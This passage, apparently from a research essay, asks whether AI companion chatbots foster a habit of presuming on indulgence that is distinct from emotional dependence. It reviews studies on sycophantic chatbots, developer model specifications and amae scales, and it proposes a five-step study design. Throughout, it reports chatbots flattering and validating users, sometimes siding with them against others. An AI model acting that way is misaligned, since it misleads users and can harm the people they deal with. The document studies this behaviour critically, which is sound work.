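*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted less interaction with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. More than 60% of the original participants were missing from the second survey, so those who remained may not have been typical.

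Interviews suggest how indulgence might contribute to harm. A user interviewed by Pang and colleagues preferred AI to real friends partly because "I need not consider AI's preferences". *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) suggests that people who get used to such an accommodating partner may come to find the give and take of human relationships a burden. One participant had become less interested in talking to her boyfriend, though she may have found him dull before she downloaded the app.

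### When indulgence helps

Between people, amae often goes with a better relationship, and many people like being asked for a favour. A chatbot can provide only part of this, because when it gives Ben his excuse for the birthday, nobody has the pleasure of being needed.

Feeling supported by a chatbot may still be worth having for someone who has nobody to rely on. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt more emotional support from an agreeable chatbot than from a neutral one (d = 0.54), and more recognition of their strengths (d = 0.73). Such support from people usually brings wider benefits, including greater intellectual humility. The researchers found no such benefits from the agreeable chatbot after three weeks, and its users' mood was no better than that of people who used a neutral or challenging one.

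Other studies have found more encouraging results for chatbots in general. De Freitas describes a six-week study in which people who used an AI companion became less lonely than people who received no help, and felt more connected to their university. Gu and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which Woebot, a therapy chatbot, reduced symptoms of depression more over two weeks than written information did. But Woebot is based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question their own thoughts, so its success is weak evidence that a chatbot that accepts whatever it hears would also help.

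Indulgence may also help people who blame themselves too readily. A woman who apologises whenever a colleague is cross with her might benefit from hearing that she did nothing wrong. In the imagined quarrels, Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, which gave some reason to consider fewer apologies a harm. Nobody had judged the real quarrels, and Cheng and colleagues explain in their preprint that they deliberately asked about ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts. Some participants who became less willing to apologise may therefore have had nothing to apologise for.

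The same reply can therefore help one person and harm another. A chatbot that is given only one side of the story often cannot tell which person it is talking to.

### Remedies for distress and remedies for indulgence

If Nora and Ben have different problems, they probably need different remedies. The table compares some options, with entries inferred from how the two problems work rather than taken from trials.

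| Step | For someone distressed by the chatbot's absence | For someone who presumes on its indulgence |
|---|---|---|
| Give notice before changing or retiring a model | Allows time to adjust | Leaves the habit as it was |
| Limit what the chatbot remembers between conversations | May slow the growth of a bond | Probably does little, since it can give way without remembering anything |
| Suggest talking to a friend | Offers comfort from someone else | Helps if the friend is willing to disagree |
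| Raise the other person's view | Does little for the distress | Reminds the user that someone else is affected |
| Decline warmly | May feel like rejection | Shows that the request was a lot to ask |

Shi and colleagues recommend several steps that would suit Nora. They want companies to warn new users that chatbots can change whom they turn to, notify people when a practical conversation becomes emotional, encourage them to confide in others, and limit how much a chatbot remembers between emotionally supportive conversations. They also want regulators to stop companies from rewarding such conversations for the time users spend on them. Shi and colleagues cite no trial showing that these steps work.

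Memory limits may not help Ben. The chatbots in the three-week experiment had no memory between conversations, yet the agreeable one still left people less satisfied with their social lives. Telling users that they are talking to AI may not help him either, since the supposed source of the advice did not affect people's willingness to repair a quarrel.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognise distress and guide people towards support in the real world, and that this cut the share of responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. That is a substantial change in what the chatbot says, but it doesn't show whether users became less distressed or less dependent.

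The best evidence on indulgence comes from experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people who read disapproving replies were more willing to make amends than people who read approving ones. The disapproving replies also contained more mentions of the other person's perspective. The researchers did not test this feature separately, so we can't be sure that mentioning the other person's perspective would be enough without the disapproval.

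A chatbot might be able to disagree warmly. A warm tone did not change people's willingness to repair a quarrel, so designers could perhaps keep it and remove the endorsement. Ben's chatbot could say that it is easy to forget a birthday, decline to blame his sister, and offer to help him write an apology.

Warmth and sycophancy may be difficult to separate in practice. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people viewed a chatbot's excitement favourably but not its obsequiousness, which suggests that they don't need fawning. But it also found that sycophancy was linked with seeming empathetic. An earlier paper by Ibrahim and colleagues reported that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

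Gu and colleagues propose a similar approach called "respectful resistance". The chatbot would stay polite without flattering anyone, respond calmly but firmly to demeaning requests, and tell users when they cross a line. This is the only one of these proposals that deals directly with Ben's swearing, but it is untested, and they warn that it could have unintended effects. For example, Ben might conclude that the software was broken.

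He might also switch to a rival chatbot. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Offering users a choice of styles is therefore unlikely to solve the problem, and a company that makes its chatbot less indulgent may lose some of the people who most need the change.

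### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, partly covers Ben's case. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) presents a version organised around five values, including human agency and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, presumably including Ben's sister.

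In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI writes that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails its users when they most need its abilities. The model should consider how a user might respond if shown consequences they had overlooked or given a chance to think again. In OpenAI's example, someone might later regret sending an angry email, and the model can help them reflect before they send it. But it should not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

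In Ben's case, this would let the chatbot point out that the excuse could hurt his sister, but not decide for him that he really wants to apologise. That seems a sensible way to handle one request, but it is less clear what the chatbot should do about a habit. Each of Ben's requests may be minor enough to grant after a gentle warning, and he could learn to ignore the warnings.

OpenAI also removed most of its detailed guidance on style. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the models' style should now follow users' preferences more closely. This could work against the passage on immediate approval if most users prefer the agreeable style, as they did in the experiment with three chatbots. KIberblick also quotes OpenAI as admitting that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

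Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which describes their intended character and emphasises virtue. A model that behaved like a good friend might object to Ben's excuse without needing a rule about birthdays. But the constitution doesn't guarantee that Claude will be firm with users. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance, which found that sycophancy was most common in relationship advice and that users can push the model towards validating them.

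## How to design a study that could settle the question

Researchers first need a new questionnaire to test, in users like Ben, whether expecting indulgence from a chatbot is separate from emotional dependence, whether it is harmful, and whether it can be measured. The five steps below are ordered roughly from least to most expensive. If the second step fails, there is little reason to pay for the fourth.

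In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) followed much of this sequence to measure a different trait, how critically people use AI. In six studies with 1,341 people, they wrote and checked items, found that the items fell into three groups, confirmed that structure in further studies, and tested whether scores were stable over time. In the last study, people with higher scores were better at judging whether a chatbot's claims were true. Presumed indulgence also needs an experiment, because a scale can predict bad behaviour that chatbots did not cause.

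### Step 1: write the items

People who expect indulgence from a chatbot should be able to score high on the amae scale even if they aren't distressed, don't use the chatbot heavily and aren't satisfied with it. "I keep going back to my chatbot because it never judges me" would be a bad item, since someone who is emotionally dependent but doesn't expect indulgence could agree with it, and so could anyone who likes the product.

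Japanese psychologists already have scales for amae between people, and several separate a healthy kind from a distorted one. Inagaki (2005), in *A Discussion of Narcissistic "Amae"*, divided Doi's late idea of narcissistic amae, which is one-sided and demanding, into three parts: a demand for special consideration, a distorted amae expressed as sulking and resentment, and an "excessive expectation of acceptance".

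The expectation of acceptance is very close to what Yamaguchi meant by presumption. In *The relationship between narcissistic amae, oblivious narcissism, and hypervigilant narcissism*, Koya, Kamiji and Okamoto (2012) gave 255 students 15 items from a scale that Inagaki built on this theory. Five of the items are about whether other people will let it pass if the respondent does something inappropriate, causes trouble through carelessness, is rude, neglects a responsibility or makes selfish demands. Researchers could adapt these items to chatbots with few changes.

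The results also give some support to the view that Ben and Nora differ. Expecting acceptance was barely correlated with sensitivity to approval (r = 0.06) and only weakly correlated with trouble calming oneself when low or anxious (r = 0.17). Demanding consideration was more strongly correlated with both (r = 0.42 and 0.32). Taking indulgence for granted was therefore fairly distinct from neediness in this sample, though the students were describing people, who can refuse.

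The best model for measuring the belief that one owes nothing back is a scale by Tamase and Aihara, which *Aspects of Adolescent Amae* (Asahara, Yamaguchi and Inoue, 2015) used with 280 students. One of its four parts, "amae rejection", covers people who want indulgence but refuse to give it. For example, they would like help when their studies go badly but don't want anyone to ask them for help. Students who scored higher on this part reported less intimacy with other people (−0.32). Scores on this part were only weakly related to the plain wish to lean on others (0.12), so refusing to give anything back is not just a stronger form of that wish.

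The division into healthy and distorted amae is harder to use in this study. Tamase and Aihara counted both the wish to lean on others and the wish to be leaned on as healthy. But Asahara and colleagues found that the wish to lean on others also correlated with sulking (0.27), and recommended treating the two wishes separately. *Development of an AMAE Scale for College Students* also covers the wish to be leaned on, which would become something like role-taking if the other party were a chatbot. It could be worth including as a contrast, because Ben should score low on it.

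The six items in this table are untested proposals. Participants would rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

| Proposed item | Part | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| If I asked the chatbot for something a good friend would object to, I would expect it to go along with me. | Presumed acceptance | May only measure knowledge of the product |
| Even when I have behaved badly, I take it for granted that the chatbot will be on my side. | Presumed acceptance | People who think they seldom behave badly have to guess |
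| However rude I am to the chatbot, it ought to stay friendly. | Presumed acceptance | Polite users may agree because they think it good design |
| I see no need to be patient with the chatbot, even after it has been patient with me. | Owing nothing back | Some users will deny that software can be patient |
| If the chatbot objects to something I have done, I don't have to consider its objection. | Owing nothing back | May measure distrust of its judgement |
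| Nothing the chatbot does for me gives me a reason to treat it well. | Owing nothing back | Nearly everyone may agree |

A pilot survey would expose most of these faults. If nine people in ten agree with an item, it does little to distinguish respondents and should go. If scores correlate with hours of use or satisfaction almost as strongly as the items correlate with each other, the items are measuring the wrong thing. Before the pilot, judges who don't know the hypothesis could match each item to one of several definitions, including emotional dependence and satisfaction. Items they often match to the wrong definition need rewriting.

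Many people may hold one attitude without the other. In that case, researchers should score the two parts separately and run the later steps on each.

A pilot study would not reveal that people are unaware that they expect indulgence. *Children's amae behavior in play therapy* (Ikeda, 2025) summarises Doi's view that people are not conscious of healthy amae, but know they want indulgence when their amae is distorted. A questionnaire might therefore detect amae in the boy who tugs at his father's sleeve but miss it in his more confident sister, and in Ben, who is more like her.

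Short stories may help, because respondents only have to predict what would happen. In *A Study of the "Amae" in Adolescence*, Toyama and Takagi gave 766 Japanese students four stories in which the main character was short of money or had suffered a setback and could turn to a parent. The students rated how much they would want to lean on the parent, how far they expected the parent to accept this, and how reluctant they would feel. Male university students wanted to lean on their fathers much more over money than after a setback (26.8 against 14.8, on a scale from 10 to 50), but they expected almost the same acceptance in both cases (33.8 against 31.8). Wanting indulgence is different from expecting it, so a chatbot study should ask about both.

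One story could be about the forgotten birthday. Respondents would say whether they would ask for the dishonest excuse, what they would expect the chatbot to do, and whether a friend could fairly object. Someone who expects the chatbot to comply but sees nothing wrong with the request does not show amae under the working definition.

Low scores need explaining too. Kobayashi and Kato (2015), in *Constructing the Amae-Type Scale (ATS) from the Perspective of Self- and Other-views*, sorted people by whether they think well of themselves and of others. Those who think well of both are "adaptive" and can show amae. The "suppressed", "hesitant" and "confused" types cannot, for different reasons. Results from 305 students in *4つの甘えタイプの人は理論的に想定されるような「甘え」を体験しているのだろうか?* (2021) were mostly in the expected direction but statistically weak, as Kobayashi and Kato (2025) acknowledge in *甘えタイプ尺度(ATS, 2015)の妥当性検証に残された課題の検討*.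 Four types may therefore be too many to borrow, but chatbot users can also score low for different reasons. One user may make no unreasonable requests of a chatbot because she thinks them wrong, and another because he is sure it will refuse.

### Step 2: test whether the scale measures something separate

The next step is to give the same people the new items and an emotional dependence scale, then compare two statistical models of their answers. The one-factor model has a single tendency behind the answers to both scales, while the two-factor model has two, which may be correlated. If Ben and Nora really differ, the two-factor model should fit the correlations among the items clearly better. Tran and colleagues calculated that 250 people would give an 88% chance of telling a close fit from a poor one in a two-factor model with 12 items, so this study would need about that many people.

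Two factors nearly always fit at least slightly better than one, because the model has an extra number to adjust. In a large sample, even a trivial improvement will be statistically significant. Items can also form separate groups merely because they are written in different styles. A second emotional dependence scale with different wording can help check for this. Its items should fall under the same factor as those of the first scale. If they form their own factor, the models are probably grouping items by style.

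Researchers therefore also need to know how far apart the two tendencies are. One measure is the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, or HTMT. It takes the average correlation between items from different scales and compares it with the average correlations between items from the same scale. Suppose, with invented data, that the average correlation across the scales is 0.30, and that the averages within them are 0.50 and 0.45. Then:

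HTMT = 0.30 / √(0.50 × 0.45) = 0.63

Researchers usually treat a ratio above 0.85 as a sign that two scales measure the same thing, so these two would pass.

A plain correlation between total scores can be misleading, because random error in the answers makes any two scales look more distinct than they are. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not random error. If two scales correlate at 0.60 and their reliabilities are 0.70 and 0.75, the estimated correlation without the error is:

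0.60 / √(0.70 × 0.75) = 0.83

That is just under the usual limit, and in a sample of a few hundred people the true figure could easily be above it. A badly written amae scale would therefore be more likely than a good one to seem to measure something new, unless researchers make the correction and report the margin of error.

If presumption and emotional dependence both followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.63 between them would mean that about one in six people in the top quarter for presumption were below average in emotional dependence. At 0.83, it would be about one in twenty, and people like Ben would be rare. Real scores for emotional dependence bunch near the bottom of the scale, so the actual proportions would differ.

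Amae-style dependence could pass the HTMT test and still be a subtype of emotional dependence. This could happen if many people are distressed without their chatbot but don't presume on its indulgence, which would lower the correlation between the two scores. Researchers should therefore count how many of the people with the highest presumption scores have low dependence scores.

They should also check that those people are calm without a chatbot. They could ask some of the high scorers to give up all chatbots for a fortnight and report how they feel each evening. If these people turn out as unsettled as Nora, their questionnaire results were wrong.

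The sample should include many people like Nora and many like Ben, and researchers should check that the results hold within each group. Combining two very different groups can create a correlation that exists in neither group, or hide one that exists in both.

### Step 3: test whether it predicts anything new

Suppose researchers want to predict how people behave after a quarrel. They first use four measures that already exist, which might be emotional dependence, problematic use, hours of use and narcissistic entitlement. Then they add the new scale as a fifth. With 400 people, and again with invented data, the explained share of the variation in behaviour rises from 0.18 to 0.24. The test of this increase is:

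F(1, 394) = (0.24 − 0.18) / ((1 − 0.24) / 394) ≈ 31

The number 394 is 400 people minus the five predictors and one for the intercept. An F above about 3.9 is statistically significant, so chance is a poor explanation for an F of 31. Six percentage points is also a respectable gain for a questionnaire. A real study should also measure reliance on chatbots for tasks and decisions, because Ben's habit may be ordinary dependency.

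The gain could still be false if the emotional dependence scale is unreliable, because the new scale may pick up dependence that the old one missed. Suppose that dependence correlates at 0.50 with bad behaviour and at 0.60 with presumption, and that presumption has no effect of its own. If researchers measure presumption perfectly but dependence with a reliability of 0.70, the new scale will still seem to explain about one extra percentage point of the variance in bad behaviour. With 400 people, that would usually be statistically significant. Researchers can guard against this by using two or three dependence scales together, or a model that allows for measurement error. If the gain then disappears, the new scale was only picking up dependence that the old one missed.

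Narcissistic entitlement, the belief that one deserves special treatment, is probably the most serious rival explanation. An entitled person might expect indulgence from everyone, including a chatbot, without the chatbot having made him worse. Koya and colleagues found a correlation of 0.29 between the expectation of acceptance and one form of entitlement, which includes getting angry when other people aren't polite enough. This is low enough that the two are not the same, but high enough to produce a misleading result if researchers ignored entitlement. Demanding special consideration correlated much more strongly with entitlement (0.55), so an amae scale that included demands would largely measure entitlement.

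A simple check is to ask the same six questions about a close friend. If Ben expects as much indulgence from his friends as from his chatbot, his habit is a personality trait. If he expects it only from the chatbot, entitlement can't be the whole explanation, but there may be less reason to worry about his sister. The most worrying result would be a high score for the chatbot, followed some months later by a rising score for friends.

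The study should also account for hours of use, because people who spend three hours a day with a chatbot have more occasions to ask for something unreasonable and less time for their families. App records are a better measure of hours than people's own estimates. Researchers should also compare people who use chatbots for similar lengths of time, since a scale that works only when comparing heavy users with light ones is just measuring hours of use.

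The study should measure outcomes by observing users' behaviour or asking someone who knows them. If the same person fills in every questionnaire, a bad mood or a habit of choosing high scores can affect all the answers and create a correlation where no real link exists. Users can also misjudge their own relationships. A user might honestly say that he gets on well with his sister when she has given up expecting an apology from him.

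Marshall asked both partners in each couple to keep a diary, and a chatbot study could do the same with a friend or relative. Each evening for two weeks, Ben's sister would report whether he had refused her anything, taken a refusal badly, apologised or done something for her. She should not know his score. Marshall also suggested that future diaries ask for a short description of each instance of amae and whether it was welcome. That would help here too, because a sister who enjoys being imposed on isn't being harmed by it.

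Relatives have their own biases, so it would be better to observe participants' behaviour too. A stranger could help a participant with a dull task, and the participant could later be asked to help the stranger. If the new scale predicts participants' self-reports but not their relatives' reports or their behaviour, the study has not shown any harm.

### Step 4: vary warmth and indulgence separately

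The next step is to give people different chatbots at random. Most experiments on sycophancy vary how much the chatbot approves of the user. This one would vary warmth as well, because warmth seems more likely to produce a bond like Nora's, while indulgence should produce a habit like Ben's. Here are four invented replies to a request for an excuse that blames his sister:

| | Indulgent | Firm |
|---|---|---|
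| Warm | "Poor you, what a horrible evening. Here's a message that makes it clear she should have reminded you." | "Poor you, what a horrible evening. I don't want to blame her for it, but I'd love to help you say sorry." |
| Cool | "Here is a message stating that she should have reminded you." | "I won't write that it was her fault. I can draft an apology." |

The firm chatbots would help with ordinary requests as readily as the indulgent ones and object only to requests that a friend could fairly refuse. All four chatbots would refuse dangerous requests and direct anyone in crisis to help. The study should exclude people at risk.

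Six weeks seems a reasonable length for the study, with a follow-up two months later. Each week, participants would discuss with their chatbot a real disagreement in which they might be partly to blame. Without this instruction, many might never ask for anything out of place, and the indulgent and firm chatbots would then respond to them identically.

Researchers should have outsiders read a sample of the conversations and rate the chatbot's warmth and indulgence separately. If the outsiders also rate the firm chatbots as colder, the study has not separated the two features, and an apparent effect of indulgence may be an effect of warmth. Participants should also fill in the new scale every week. If indulgent chatbots don't make people presume more, the experiment has tested sycophancy, not amae.

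At the end of the study, researchers would make the chatbot unavailable for several days and ask participants how they felt. Participants should agree beforehand that interruptions may happen. Researchers would also observe how participants respond to a refusal, whether they return a favour and whether they apologise. For each participant, they would collect reports from a friend who doesn't know which chatbot the participant used.

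| Conclusion | Distress when the chatbot is unavailable | Behaviour towards other people |
|---|---|---|
| Two harms | Higher after warm chatbots, whether indulgent or firm | Worse after indulgent chatbots, whether warm or cool, and also among people who are not distressed |
| One harm | Higher after the same chatbots that worsen behaviour | Worse mainly among people who have become distressed |
| No harm | Much the same in all four groups | Much the same in all four groups |

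The results may be less clear-cut. Indulgence could worsen behaviour while warmth has no effect on distress, perhaps because six weeks is too short for a bond to form. That would still support the idea of a harm separate from emotional dependence, even though the experiment produced no one like Nora. Indulgence could also do harm only when combined with warmth, which would make the two problems harder to separate than the hypothesis assumes.

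Comparing distressed and calm participants would give weaker evidence than comparing the four chatbots, because the researchers would not have assigned distress at random. People who become distressed may have been lonelier or more impulsive from the start. The most informative chatbots are the warm but firm one and the cool but indulgent one. If the hypothesis is right, people who use the first should become more like Nora, and people who use the second more like Ben.

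Even if a study finds a clear effect, the cause might be ordinary sycophancy rather than an expectation of indulgence. If a chatbot tells Ben that his sister is in the wrong, he may not apologise to her because he believes it. Cheng and colleagues found something like this after a single conversation, so the effect doesn't require a habit. Researchers should therefore also measure how participants handle quarrels they never mentioned to the chatbot. If Ben becomes slower to apologise to a colleague he has never mentioned to it, a habit of being indulged might be the reason, because the chatbot gave him no advice about that quarrel.

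This experiment varies how indulgent the chatbot is, which changes what people expect only indirectly. A shorter experiment could vary their expectations directly. Everyone would use the same moderately agreeable chatbot for one session, but half would first read that it goes along with almost anything, and half that it often objects. Any difference in how they then treated a stranger would come from what they expected. The effect would probably be small, and the experiment couldn't run for several weeks because people would find out what the chatbot was really like.

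Ibrahim and colleagues found effects of about 0.2 standard deviations for some of their outcomes. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size, researchers would need about 785 people to finish the study, or nearly 200 for each chatbot. They would need four times as many to detect an equally large difference between the effect of indulgence with a warm chatbot and its effect with a cool one. A study of 200 people in all would probably miss an effect of 0.2, so a finding of "no harm" would be weak evidence that indulgence is harmless.

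Many participants will also leave early, and more may leave the firm chatbot because people tend to prefer an agreeable one. Those who stayed with the firm chatbot would then be unusually tolerant of being told no, which would make indulgence look more harmful than it is. A difference in dropout rates between the groups would be a warning sign of this bias. Researchers should try to collect the final measures from everyone they assigned to a chatbot, including those who stopped using it.

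### Step 5: check that the scale means the same in Japan and elsewhere

Ben might get the same score in London as a man in Osaka and mean something different by it. Measurement invariance is evidence that a scale works in the same way in different groups. Researchers usually test it in three stages, and each stage asks for more than the one before:

- The items form the same groups in both countries.
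- Each item is equally closely tied to the underlying tendency in both countries.
- People with the same underlying tendency give the same average answer to each item, whichever country they live in.

If the items group differently in the two countries, the scale isn't measuring the same thing in both. If only the last stage fails, researchers can still study what the scale predicts within each country, but they can't compare the countries' averages. Suppose Japanese users average 3.4 on the six items and British users average 2.9. If the whole gap comes from two items, on which the Japanese average is 1.5 points higher, British users may presume just as much. They may find it ruder to admit to the requests those two items describe.

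Translation is an obvious source of error. For their Spanish scale, Tran and colleagues had one bilingual researcher translate the items and another review them. An academic who had never seen the scale then translated them back into English, and the senior author compared the result with the original. A Japanese version would need the same checks, but a faithful translation would not be enough. The items should not use the word amaeru, since English has no equivalent. Local judges should rate how out of place each request is, and researchers may have to use different stories in each country to make the requests seem equally out of place.

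It would be sensible to write some of the items in Japanese first. A scale written entirely in English and then translated may work equally well in both countries only because it leaves out whatever is particular to Japan.

Researchers should run the same tests on men and women, as Lau and colleagues did for their scale. In Toyama and Takagi's study, girls and young women expected more acceptance from their parents than boys and young men did. Kawano surveyed 403 students for *A Consideration on psychology of Amae in university students* and found that women's expectations of being indulged were related to whether they showed amae, held back or avoided it. If men and women score differently on presuming on chatbots, the difference might be real, or the items might suit one sex better.

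Researchers also need to compare users of companion chatbots with users of general assistants. Someone who uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets may read "It ought to stay friendly" as a remark about customer service, while someone who talks to a Replika every night may read it as a remark about loyalty. If the scale doesn't measure the same thing in both groups, researchers can't combine them in one analysis and would have to repeat the second step separately for each group.
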